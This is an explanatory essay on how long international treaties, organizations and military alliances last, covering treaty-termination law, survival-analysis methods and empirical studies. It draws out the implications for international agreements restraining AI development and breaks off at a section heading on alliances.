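# How long international treaties, alliances and organizations last, and what that implies for agreements to restrain AI

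## What does it mean for a treaty to last, and how is its lifespan measured?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Governments use treaties to settle borders, lower tariffs, share rivers, limit weapons and found organizations. Some treaties outlive everyone who signed them, while others collapse within a few years. Political scientists and lawyers have tried to measure how long agreements survive, how they end, and whether their wording makes any difference. An AI restraint agreement, which would limit the development or scale of advanced AI internationally, would be useful only for as long as it held. The record of older agreements is the best available evidence on how long that might be.

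Researchers also study regimes, alliances and intergovernmental organizations (IGOs). A regime is the set of rules, norms and practices that governs states' conduct in one area, whether or not a single treaty contains them. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) defines an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts a body as an IGO only if it has at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. These categories overlap; NATO, for example, is both an alliance and an IGO, and it rests on a treaty.

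### How a treaty ends in law

The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 42 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave it, only under the treaty's own provisions or the Convention's. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the text, described remaining in force as a treaty's normal state and intended the list of grounds for ending one to be exhaustive, so a state that wants to leave must show that one of those grounds applies.

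The simplest endings are the ones the parties planned. A treaty may have a fixed term, after which it lapses unless the parties renew it, or a withdrawal clause, which lets one party leave lawfully, usually after giving notice. The parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all agree, whatever its terms. One state's exit from a bilateral treaty ends it for both, while a multilateral treaty normally continues for everyone who stays (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). A few treaties set a minimum number of parties. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than six. Without such a clause, a multilateral treaty stays in force even when its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect.

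Some treaties have no exit provision, and the Convention's drafters disagreed about whether parties could leave them. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the Commission in 1957, presumed that such treaties ran indefinitely, with exceptions for classes such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that parties could leave trade treaties and alliances, but that peace, boundary and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The eventual compromise, Article 56, lets a party leave a treaty with no exit provision only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

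Other grounds depend on events after signature:

- **Material breach** is a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a bilateral treaty it entitles the other side to terminate or suspend. In a multilateral one the remaining parties must agree unanimously to terminate, though a single party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. That description fits many disarmament treaties, where one state's rearmament endangers all the others.
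- **Impossibility** requires the permanent disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to carrying out the treaty.
- **Fundamental change of circumstances** requires a change that the parties did not foresee, in conditions that were an essential basis of their consent, with the effect of radically transforming what they still have to do.
- **Replacement** occurs when all the parties conclude a later treaty on the same subject and either intend it to govern or make the two texts impossible to apply together.

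A treaty also ends if it conflicts with a newly emerged peremptory norm, a rule from which international law permits no exception. The Convention does not settle how the outbreak of war affects a treaty.

A breach gives the injured side a right to end the treaty, but that side may choose not to use it, and the treaty then stays in force. A state also cannot leave a treaty just by announcing its departure. Helfer notes that a state that ignores the conditions for exit and stops complying is still a party, and may be in breach.

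A treaty can also end through desuetude, which is long disuse without a formal act. The Commission considered making this a separate ground for termination but decided against it. In its commentary on the draft articles, it reasoned that disuse may be the factual cause of an ending, but the legal basis is the parties' consent, which lawyers infer from their conduct. Treaties that end this way are hard to record in a dataset because they have no definite end date.

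### Four meanings of lasting

A treaty's legal life runs from its entry into force to one of the endings above. Its effective life, which may be shorter, is the period in which it constrains the parties that matter. A third measure is how long the essential parties stay in. An essential party is a state whose exit or cheating would defeat the agreement's purpose. A fourth is how long the cooperation lasts, since it can continue through successor agreements after the original treaty ends. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same point about organizations, noting that states can abolish a body while the rules it administered continue.

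A dispute on the Danube shows how all four can differ. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and operate a joint system of works on the river for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the works in 1989, and in May 1992 it gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia, which had been building a substitute on its own, diverted the river that October, and Slovakia took its place as a party in January 1993. Hungary argued that necessity, impossibility, changed circumstances, Czechoslovakia's breach and new environmental law had each justified termination. The International Court of Justice (1997), in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, rejected every argument and held, by eleven votes to four, that the notice had no legal effect. The court found that necessity could excuse a failure to perform,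 but that the treaty "may in fact be dormant" and still exist. It found that the political and economic upheaval since 1977 was not closely enough connected to the purpose of a dam project, and that Czechoslovakia's breach came after Hungary's notice and resulted from Hungary's own conduct. It also held that the treaty had not ended just because both sides had broken it.

In 1997 the treaty was still legally in force after twenty years, but it had constrained Hungary for about twelve. One of its two original parties no longer existed, although a successor had inherited the obligations. Whether cooperation would resume depended on negotiations that the Court ordered the two states to hold. A researcher could defensibly record this treaty in a dataset as either a failure at age twelve or a survivor at age twenty.

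Most datasets come closer to recording legal life, because formal acts have dates. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni chose to study organizations partly because member states can disband them, whereas a set of norms without an organization can only fade as states stop acting on it. For an AI restraint agreement, the effective life and the conduct of the essential parties matter more than the legal status of the text. Lifespans from legal records will overstate effective life more often than they understate it.

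### Measuring a lifespan when some treaties have not ended

Even after a researcher decides which ending to count, the final lifespan of any treaty still in force when the count stops is unknown. The researcher knows only that it is at least as long as the treaty's age so far. Statisticians call this censoring, and medical statisticians have already worked out how to handle it. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, begins with the same problem in patients, some of whom have not yet had the event in question when a study closes.

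Let T be the lifespan of an agreement. The survival function is the share of agreements still alive at each age t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that an agreement ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. If 100 treaties reach the age of ten and four of them end within the following year, the hazard at that age is 4 percent a year, however many ended earlier. With yearly hazards, survival is the product of the chances of getting through each year:

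S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

In continuous time, the corresponding formula is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the area under the hazard curve up to age t. The survival function and the hazard therefore determine each other. The hazard is often more informative because it shows directly whether surviving agreements become more or less likely to end as they age.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher observes ten treaties until 2026. Five have ended, at ages 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20. The other five are still in force, at ages 6, 15, 25, 30 and 40.

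The five treaties that ended lasted 9.6 years on average. This figure underestimates how long such treaties last, because it counts only treaties that have already ended, which excludes the longest-lived ones. A treaty that began in 1996, for example, can be included in 2026 only if it lasted thirty years or less. Four of the five surviving treaties have already lasted longer than 9.6 years. Counting the survivors as if they all ended today raises the average to 16.4 years, which is still too low because none of them has ended.

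The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses the survivors without pretending to know when they will end. At each age tⱼ at which some treaty ended, the researcher counts the treaties under observation just before that age, nⱼ, and the number that ended, dⱼ, and multiplies the surviving shares together:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over every tⱼ up to t

| Age at ending | Treaties under observation just before (nⱼ) | Endings (dⱼ) | Share getting past that age | S(t) |
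|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.43 |

Only seven treaties are under observation at age eight, because the one that is now six years old can be counted only up to age six. The estimated curve drops below one half at age 20, so the median lifespan is 20 years, about twice the average lifespan of the five treaties that ended. Researchers usually report medians because lifespans are heavily skewed. The ten treaties were in force for a combined 164 years, and five of them ended, a rate of roughly three endings per hundred treaty-years.

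The right-hand end of such a curve is less reliable because it rests on few treaties. Only three remain under observation after age 20, and none after age 40. A standard 95 percent interval around the estimate of 0.43 runs from about 0.09 to 0.77. Real studies have hundreds of agreements, but they too have few left at the oldest ages, and claims about very long-lived agreements depend on those few.

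The method also assumes that censoring is uninformative. According to Clark and colleagues, this means that cases that drop out of observation should be as likely to have the event later as cases that remain. The newest treaties are censored at the youngest ages. If governments now write more fragile agreements than they did in 1950, the survival estimates at higher ages will come from older, more durable treaties and overstate how long new ones will last. Desuetude adds a separate difficulty, which statisticians call interval censoring. The researcher knows that a treaty was working at one date and defunct by another, but has to guess when it stopped working.

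### Different endings, different risks

A single survival curve does not distinguish a treaty that the parties replaced with a stronger one from a treaty that failed because it was broken in secret. Leeds and Savun objected to earlier work that equated the end of an alliance with its violation, when violation accounted for only about a third of the cases in their sample.

The remedy is to treat the ways of ending as competing risks, each with its own hazard rate. *Competing risks and the clinical community* has a helpful picture of these hazards as momentary forces that draw a subject out of its present state and into one outcome or another. If hₖ(t) is the hazard of ending in way k, the overall hazard is the sum of the separate ones, and the probability of having ended in way k by age t is

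Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) hₖ(u) du

Statisticians call Fₖ the cumulative incidence. It is the share of agreements surviving at each age multiplied by the risk of that particular ending at that age, added up across ages.

Running the Kaplan-Meier method on violations alone, and counting every other ending as censoring, overstates the chance of violation. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that this shortcut describes an ideal world in which the other kinds of ending do not exist. In practice, a treaty that its parties have already renegotiated can no longer be violated. Suppose that in the invented sample the treaties that ended at 3, 12 and 20 years ended in violation, and the other two in renegotiation. The shortcut gives a 44 percent chance of violation by age 20, while the correct figure, the cumulative incidence, is 36 percent. For renegotiation, the shortcut gives 24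 percent and the correct figure is 21 percent. The shortcut figures add up to 68 percent, although only 57 percent of treaties have ended by that age on the Kaplan-Meier estimate for all endings together.

To ask whether some feature of an agreement affects its survival, most researchers use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may take any shape over time, the x's are features such as the number of parties or the presence of a withdrawal clause, and the β's are their weights, estimated from the data. The hazard ratio is exp(β). Clark and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.58 in a lung cancer trial, meaning that patients on the combined treatment had 42 percent less risk of relapse at any given time than patients on radiotherapy alone. Similarly, if treaties with some clause had a ratio of 0.58, then among treaties still in force at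 a given age, those with the clause would be 42 percent less likely to end in the next short period. It would not mean that they last 42 percent longer. Researchers can also fit the model to one kind of ending at a time, as *Analyses of cancer incidence and other morbidities in neutron irradiated B6CF1 mice* does for separate causes of death.

The basic model assumes that the ratio stays the same at every age, which may not hold for treaties. A clause might matter a great deal in the first five years and hardly at all after thirty. States also write their own clauses, unlike patients in a trial, who do not choose their treatment. If nervous governments insist on easy exit, treaties with easy exit will end sooner even if the clause itself has no effect.

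### Which treaties get into the sample

Some of the bias in this field comes from studying famous survivors. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni observes that the large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War contains few comparisons with alliances that dissolved once the threat receded. Long-lived organizations may share certain features, but researchers can't tell whether those features helped without checking whether defunct organizations had them too. Finding the defunct organizations and adding them to the dataset is laborious but possible.

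No such correction exists for treaties that states never signed. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the standard statement of this problem. It responds to a group of scholars, which it calls the managerial school, who had found that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. The paper tells a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to be broken.

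Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth of cooperation by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two states that would each set a 100 percent tariff in the absence of a treaty. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheating requires the threat of a longer punishment. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even with the threat of permanent retaliation, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent.

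Evidence from arms control partly supports their thesis. The first two strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union required little of either side. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level and allowed increases in submarine-launched missiles, and SALT II permitted total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms are harder to reconcile with the thesis, because they made large cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the cuts look deep only by comparison with the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. This may well be right, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, since one can always attribute the success of a deep treaty to a change in what the parties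 wanted. They admit that their measure of depth is crude, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

Their argument is about compliance, so applying it to lifespan is an extension. A state that loses little by keeping a treaty has little reason to break it or leave it, so shallow treaties should have a low hazard of violation and withdrawal. They may also have a higher hazard of desuetude, because nobody minds much when they lapse. It is an open question which effect is larger in the legal record. For an agreement that stopped states from building AI systems they would otherwise have built, the main concern is violation and withdrawal, and a sample full of shallow treaties will tend to understate that hazard. Agreements under which governments gave up something they wanted are a closer comparison, but there are far fewer of them.

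## How long do international organizations last?

In 1998 the political economist Susan Strange asked in an essay why international organizations never die. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds the assumption behind that question in several schools of thought. Rational institutionalists, following Robert Keohane, hold that an organization is easier to maintain than to create, and that it becomes more valuable as members learn to use it and adapt their practices to it. Constructivists, who study how norms shape what states want, expect governments to take a long-standing organization for granted. Theorists of bureaucracy expect an organization's staff to find new tasks once the old one is finished. Realists, who regard organizations as instruments of powerful states, are the exception, though even they allow for a delay between a shift in power and the end of an organization.

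Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset covers 561 IGOs that states founded directly between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. The dataset excludes organizations set up by existing IGOs. An earlier study of the years 1981 to 1992 found that such offshoots ended at a significantly higher rate, so 39 percent may be too low for, say, an agency that the United Nations creates by resolution.

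### How they ended

An organization can expire with its founding treaty, as the European Coal and Steel Community did in 2002. Its members can also dissolve it, replace it or merge it into another body. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as having fallen into disuse (desuetude) after more than ten years without activity.

| Way of ending | Organizations | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|
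| Replacement by a successor | 61 | 28% |
| Dissolution | 58 | 27% |
| Desuetude | 48 | 22% |
| Merger or absorption | 40 | 18% |
| Expiry of the founding treaty | 4 | 2% |
| Unknown | 6 | 3% |

(The published categories add up to 217, one short of the total.)

Nearly half of the organizations that ended passed their work on to another body. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts a replacement as an ending only if the membership, mandate or function changed significantly. By this rule, the League of Nations ended when the United Nations replaced it, but the Union of American Republics did not end when it became the Organization of American States in 1948. If only dissolution, disuse and expiry count, about 20 percent of the 561 organizations ended, half the headline figure. The lower figure is the better guide to whether states will keep cooperating on a subject, and the higher one to whether a particular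 set of rules and powers will survive.

The 218 organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Of these, 22 percent ended within ten years of their founding and 51 percent within twenty. These figures leave out the survivors, so they understate the typical lifespan. Eleven of the 24 organizations that states founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied the Kaplan-Meier method to a sample of 150 IGOs and found a median lifespan of about 65 years, counting replacements and mergers as endings. If organizations ended at a constant rate, that median would mean about 1.1 percent of existing organizations end each year.

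### Wars and other shocks

The rate at which international organizations end has varied widely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calculated that 19 percent of existing organizations ended in the 1910s, 25 percent in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s. The share had fallen to 5 percent by the 1980s, but it rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Spread evenly over each decade, these shares equal about 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s and 0.5 percent a year in the 1980s. Some regions had much higher rates. In Europe, 78 percent of existing organizations ended in the 1930s and 67 percent in the 1940s, and 60 percent ended in Africa in the 1960s, during decolonization.

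She compared the 47 organizations that existed on the eve of the First World War to see which kinds survived it. Sixteen had ended by 1929, and she treats all of them as having probably ended because of the war, though this is doubtful for any that lasted into the late 1920s. Nine of the 12 European organizations ended, compared with four of the 25 global ones. Both security organizations ended, as did six of the ten economic ones, but only two of the 19 technical ones. The survivors had 14 members on average in 1914, while those that ended had seven. Average age was nearly the same in both groups, at 23 and 22 years. The categories are small and they overlap. A typical survivor was global, technical and open to any state, so the comparison cannot show which of these features protected it.

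Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up article, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), uses slightly revised data and extends the comparison across the twentieth century. She identified turbulent periods from an index of yearly changes in the relative power of major states, and added the Great Depression and African decolonization, which the index does not capture.

| Period | Endings per decade, all organizations | Non-technical | Technical |
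|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35% | 46% | 11% |
| 1929–1938 (Great Depression) | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 38% | 16% |
| 1956–1967 (decolonization) | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 1968–1978 | 8% | 12% | 6% |
| 1979–1988 | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 18% | 9% |

Her earlier work had found many endings in the 1930s and 1960s, so adding those two periods did not independently test the idea that shocks end organizations. The contrast between the wars and the quiet years from 1968 to 1988 does not depend on that choice. Technical bodies were much less likely to end than others in both world wars, but not in the Depression or during decolonization. She suspects that they ran out of money in the Depression. Several of those that ended during decolonization had brought colonial powers and former colonies together to collect statistics or do agricultural research, and the new governments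 may have seen them as tools of foreign influence.

### Which features go with a longer life

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also fitted a Cox model to 553 of the organizations. She ran it once counting every ending and once treating replacements and mergers as survival. Her coefficients convert to the following hazard ratios.

| Comparison | Every ending | Dissolution, desuetude and expiry only |
|---|---|---|
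| Security against technical organizations | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| European against global | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| African against global | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Ten more member states | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The gap between security and technical organizations is the most credible of these results. In the right-hand column, both groups differ significantly from economic organizations, the model's reference group, in opposite directions. The gap is wider in that column because states tend to reorganize a technical body that no longer suits them, but let a security body end when the threat behind it recedes. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a US-led alliance against communism, dissolved after the United States improved its relations with China, and the Warsaw Pact ended in 1991 with no successor.

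The evidence for a difference between regional and global organizations is much weaker. In the right-hand column, no region differs significantly from the global group. States replace or merge regional bodies more often than global ones, but the model gives little evidence that they abandon the cooperation itself more often.

Having ten more members is associated with a 27 percent lower hazard, or 36 percent lower when replacements and mergers count as survival. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured membership at the end of each organization's life, or in 2015 for those still operating. Organizations that last longer have more time to recruit, and failing ones may lose members before they close. The long-lived organizations that survived the First World War grew from an average of 18 members in 1914 to 125 in 2015. Some of the association must therefore exist because organizations gain members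 as they survive. She also warns that effective organizations may attract more members.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up article avoids this problem by counting members at the start of each of two periods. Organizations that survived from 1968 to 1978 had an average of 28 members at the start, while those that ended had eight. For 1939 to 1949, the averages were 23 and 20. Size may therefore help organizations survive in ordinary times but do little in a world war. Debre and Dijkstra, who used yearly membership figures, found that size had no significant effect on the risk of death, but with only 36 deaths in their sample, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

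One result in the Cox table contradicts the text around it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that organizations open to all states survive better than those that restrict their membership, and her First World War figures support this, since 17 percent of the open organizations ended, against 52 percent of the restricted ones. But the coefficient for geographically restricted membership is −2.97, a hazard ratio of about 0.05, which would make such organizations about 95 percent less likely to end at any given age. The signs could be an error. They could also result from overlap between the variables, because 94 of the 110 global organizations are open and 119 of the 121 intercontinental ones are restricted. When two features nearly always occur together, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects, and it often produces large coefficients with opposite signs.

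This also affects how to read the sevenfold figure for Europe. Both coefficients apply to a European organization with geographically restricted membership, and together they put its hazard at 0.37 times that of an open global organization with the same number of members. This comparison has little practical use because few regional bodies have as many members as a global one, but it shows that the regional ratio can mislead when quoted alone. The raw shares are safer to quote. By 2015, 41 percent of regional organizations and 28 percent of global ones had ended.

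### The rivers, the post and the railways

The oldest international organization, the Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine, dates from 1815 and still operates. The European Commission of the Danube, created by the 1856 Treaty of Paris, lasted until 1939. Both kept a trade route open, ran their own vessels and issued detailed rules for shipping. The Danube commission could also collect tolls and borrow on private markets. When the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 brought it close to bankruptcy, it issued bonds secured on the tolls. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks it plausible that such powers and expertise helped both commissions survive the First World War. The victors did change the membership of both, expelling Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission, and they moved the Rhine commission's headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg.

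The Rhine commission survived the Second World War, but the Danube commission did not. Germany renounced its cooperation with the river commissions in November 1936 and declared the Danube commission dissolved in 1940. After 1945 the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the Danube. It rejected Western proposals to revive the commission, and a new convention followed without the Western powers. The Western Allies kept control of the Rhine, and its commission continued. Because the two bodies had similar functions and were both many decades old, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes their different fates mainly to who controlled the territory.

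The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, and the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, are more typical long-lived organizations. Each was the first body to organize broad cooperation in its field, and postal and telegraph services everywhere adapted to their rules. Later organizations for radio and long-distance telephony eventually ceded their functions to the Telecommunication Union. Everyone loses by abandoning common standards, and in most years no state gains much power from them. This can change, as in 2018, when Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Postal Union on the grounds that its subsidized rates favoured Chinese traders.

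Other technical bodies have not lasted as well. The International Copyright Organization seemed likely to survive when it began in 1952, since it had a fairly technical subject and 14 members on four continents, and the world was relatively calm. It ended in 1971, after a long dispute between countries that exported copyrighted works and developing countries that imported them. The International Conference for Promoting the Technical Unification of the Railways worked from 1882 to make rolling stock interchangeable across Europe. Armies moved by rail, so France and Germany fought for control of the conference. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it was practically deadlocked after 1914 but was not formally dissolved until 1938. An organization that set limits on AI would also have a technical subject with military value, so the good record of postal and measurement bodies is a poor guide to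 its prospects.

### Does the risk fall with age?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the risk of an international organization ending is highest in its first thirty years, then declines and levels off at around fifty years. Debre and Dijkstra found a similar pattern, with the risk leveling off at about forty years. Age might protect an organization because its staff accumulate expertise and its members build routines around it. Age may also be a sign that the organization shaped the rules of its field before any competitor appeared.

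She cautions that very few organizations last a hundred years, so estimates for that age are uncertain. She also notes that hundred-year-old organizations come from a different era than fifty-year-old ones, and the era, rather than age, may explain differences in their survival. The hazard can also fall with age even if growing older makes no organization safer, because the most fragile ones die first.

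Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that being young adds most to an organization's risk of ending when times are turbulent, but her figures only partly support this. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 percent of organizations less than ten years old ended, about twice the overall rate. From 1914 to 1923, however, young organizations ended at the same rate as all organizations, 35 percent. From 1989 to 1998, only 10 percent of young organizations ended, against 18 percent overall.

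### Secretariats and design

Debre and Dijkstra asked whether an organization's design affects how long it lasts. They drew their 150 IGOs from a standard list of 534, matching its mix of policy fields and regions and including the most prominent ones, such as the United Nations and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had been absorbed into another organization. They modelled death and replacement as separate risks.

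Secretariat size was the clearest predictor of death. Organizations with more than fifty permanent staff had a hazard of death about 77 percent lower than smaller ones over the period since 1815, and 89 percent lower in the model that starts in 1945. Only four large organizations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Allied commission that administered the Rhineland after the First World War, the Soviet bloc's economic council (Comecon) and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

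Staff can broker compromises between members, find new work or raise money elsewhere. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other governments and kept running. Even the small International Bureau of Education, which had 15 members, found new work when the Second World War made its annual conference impossible. Its secretariat supplied prisoners of war with more than 600,000 books by the end of the war and issued postal stamps to pay for them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes the bureau as a typical survivor of the war, although her dataset counts its absorption into UNESCO in 1969 as an ending.

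The estimate for staff may be too large. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra recorded an organization without exact numbers as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some large organizations that failed and were poorly documented may therefore have been counted as small, which would exaggerate the advantage of large ones. States also give more staff to organizations that they value and would keep anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and claim only an association between design and survival.

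Organizations with stronger institutions, such as arbitration or enforcement mechanisms, were replaced at a rate about 81 percent lower than those with weaker institutions. Disagreement among members, measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly, made replacement more likely but had no clear effect on death.

Debre and Dijkstra also expected flexible organizations to last longer, but found no such effect. Their combined measure of flexibility covered withdrawal clauses, amendment or expiry provisions, loosely worded mandates and majority voting. It had a hazard ratio for death of 1.13, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.4 to 3.4, so the data are consistent with flexibility cutting the risk by more than half or tripling it. The estimate is imprecise partly because only about a quarter of the organizations lack amendment or withdrawal provisions, which leaves few to compare. When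 they examined majority voting separately, they found that organizations using it had a higher risk of death in their early years but a lower one from about the age of 12 or 13.

None of the outside pressures that Debre and Dijkstra tested predicted an organization's death. These pressures included war between members, falling national incomes and changes in the balance of power among members. Their findings are compatible with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results because the two studies measure different things. A war between two members is far more common, and usually far less disruptive, than the collapse of an international order. Debre and Dijkstra also observe that three of the four large organizations died after massive shocks: German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

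### When major organizations die

A simple count of endings gives a minor commodity study group the same weight as the League of Nations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) counts major and minor organizations separately. It classes an organization as major if it met any of three criteria: having at least half of the world's states as members at some point, having strong institutions such as a court, or having at least fifty staff. It does not count replacements and mergers as deaths. Of the 534 organizations on the standard list, 140 (26 percent) had died. The rate was 10 percent for the 153 major organizations and 33 percent for the 381 minor ones. None of the eleven that met all three criteria had died.

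They then checked the individual records and found five more deaths among major organizations, which brings the total to 21 and the death rate to about 14 percent. As with membership in the Cox model, some of the gap arises because an organization that survives has longer to attract half the world's states. The theories that organizations rarely die still fit this group fairly well, but they fit the whole population badly. If creating an organization were as hard as those theories suppose, states would rarely have discarded an existing body to negotiate a new one, but they did so 61 times in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data.

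The 21 organizations died for different reasons. Some lost their purpose, such as the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, which depended on Soviet power, and the International Refugee Organization, which had partly fulfilled its mandate. Governments thought others had performed badly, above all the League of Nations. A few lost out to competitors, and war in Rwanda forced the staff of a river-basin organization to evacuate. Members leaving can also contribute, although Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that only some exits hasten an organization's end.

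*The Survival of International Organizations* (2025), by Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, examines how organizations respond to threats, using six case studies based on more than 100 interviews. Some leaders and officials fought hard to keep their organizations relevant, while others were more cautious. Their ability to tailor a response depended on the quality of leadership, the organization's structure and its outside networks. The cases show much more about how staff respond than a count of employees can, but six are too few to establish how much good leadership lowers the risk that an organization will end.

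### Alive on paper

All these studies classify organizations as either alive or dead. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, added a third category, zombies, for organizations that still exist but do very little. Among international economic organizations since 1950, she judged about 52 percent to be functioning, 38 percent to be zombies and 10 percent to be essentially dead. Roughly two in five of the surviving organizations were therefore barely working. Organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy autonomously. Her figures cover only economic organizations, but they give some idea of how much legal records can overstate the time an organization remains effective.

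Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major defunct organizations, a somewhat broader set than the 21 deaths above. They found that legal arrangements or assets had continued in other institutions in 21 of the 26 cases. The International Institute of Agriculture, for example, shaped the design of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which organizations are alive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, citing Gray, writes that the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Dijkstra and Debre write that it has not met since 2007 and count it as dead, even though its secretariat still operates. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, which makes it easier to tell a temporary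 lull from a lasting decline.

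## How long do military alliances last, and how do they end?

Security organizations end sooner than technical ones, and a typical military alliance has even less to sustain it, since it usually has no staff or headquarters. Leeds and Savun followed 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Two-thirds of them made no explicit provision for military coordination in peacetime, so they depended only on each government's willingness to keep a written promise.

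The data come from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP), which codes the texts of military alliances. Leeds and Savun left out multilateral alliances, whose members can leave on different dates, and pure nonaggression pacts, which require no active cooperation. They followed the rest through 2001.

| Outcome | Alliances | Share of all 304 | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
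| Violation | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
| Fulfilment | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| Loss of independence | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
| Censored | 44 | 15% | – |

Leeds and Savun give a mean of 9.3 years for the 260 alliances that ended, but the means in the table imply about 10.6. Both figures leave out the 44 censored cases, which are 27 alliances still in force in 2001 and 17 that the same partners had replaced with a new alliance containing the same main obligations.

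The 260 endings occurred over roughly 3,900 alliance-years, so about 7 percent of existing alliances ended each year. At a constant 7 percent, half would be gone within ten years. The equivalent rate for international organizations, from Debre and Dijkstra's median, is about 1.1 percent. Part of the gap is mechanical, because one partner's departure ends a bilateral alliance but seldom ends an organization. Violations alone ran at about 2.7 percent a year. (Both alliance rates are slightly too high, because the count of alliance-years omits 15 of the alliances.)

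Leeds and Savun coded an alliance as violated if a member broke a major provision or abrogated the alliance before its scheduled end. This category mixes breaches with open exits, so it can't be used to count the allies that cheated while claiming to comply. They did not try to identify the guilty party, since each government had reason to blame the other. An alliance ended by loss of independence if an outside power took control of a member, as happened to Britain's alliance with Poland in 1939. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the coders recorded the German-Austrian alliance as violated, and Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy as ended by loss of independence.

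ATOP's coders dated an alliance's end from government announcements where they could find them. Otherwise, they looked for an expired term, a clear violation, a break in diplomatic relations, or a new agreement that absorbed or contradicted the old one. If they found none of these, they recorded the alliance as still in force. Some alliances that both governments had forgotten are therefore probably still listed as in force, which lengthens the recorded lifespans.

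### Why the alliances that states kept were the shortest

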